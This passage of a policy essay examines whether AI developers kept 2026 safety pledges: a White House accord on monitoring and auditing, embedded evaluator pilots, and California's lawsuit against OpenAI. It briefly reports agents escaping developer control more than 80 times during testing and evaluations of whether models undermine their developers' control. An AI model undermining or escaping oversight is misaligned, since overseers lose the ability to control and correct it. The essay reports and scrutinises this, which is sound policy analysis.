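Rivals could not easily have used these pauses to coordinate. OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume training. It resumed on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have kept believing training was paused until three weeks after it resumed. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself.

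### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is the nearest thing to a joint promise, and its text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

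1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports.

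The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. It also doesn't specify how much compute, staff or time companies should devote to safety. The accord is therefore not a safety floor in the sense used here, because a company could satisfy all four points with a safety team of ten or a thousand.

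AI Central, an opinion blog hostile to the companies' safety campaign, adds that the accord has no deadlines or penalties. It argues that the signatories already had all four layers and had spent September demanding much stronger rules. It also suggests they may be drafting their own future regulation, because the accord says lawmakers may later turn its steps into law. That motive is speculative, but if the companies were already doing what they promised, their compliance would be weak evidence that they keep safety promises.

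### Did the companies let evaluators in?

The pledge on embedded evaluators was more demanding. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on September 12, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it with "employee-like access". This was the closest the developers came in 2026 to exchanging promises about the same measure.

Anthropic had largely kept its promise by December. After some bargaining, METR's team began work there in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

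The first assessment under the arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November study of Anthropic's pace of progress. The study was heavily redacted, but Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely and say where the missing evidence mattered. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing.

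OpenAI had done less. On November 16 it announced four pilot projects in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Four months, with access agreed question by question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in training, and the systems that monitor models | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR choosing its own priorities inside it |
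| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce itself denies that this is what Altman promised. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full findings. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain an evaluation's limits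 in public as essential.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio. Transluce's description of its own access supports him, though he may have reason to be harsh.

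The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. When OpenAI announced the pilots, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, which requires only an outside auditor or evaluator. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A weak common standard can thus let a company respectably meet the minimum instead of keeping a stronger promise of its own.

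OpenAI followed through late and only in part, though the pilots may still grow into what Altman described. Anthropic does not appear to have retaliated by restricting METR, which is encouraging for an agreement whose members must tolerate some uneven compliance. But Anthropic did not require OpenAI to match its commitment, so the episode did not test a conditional agreement.

### Can anyone else enforce a promise?

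A state may be able to sue OpenAI over its broken or half-kept promises, though its rivals could not. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its pilots, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, yet "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also refers to OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every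 major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If California wins, breaking a public safety promise could become expensive even where developers have no agreement with one another. The penalty would fall on the developer that broke its promise, and its rivals would not have to cut their own safety work to punish it. But developers might respond by making vaguer promises, since a company that says it takes safety seriously is harder to sue than one that promises 20% of its compute to safety.

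A developer's safety effort remains hard to measure even in a lawsuit. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state that can demand documents struggles to find out what happened inside a developer, competitors without that power would find it even harder.
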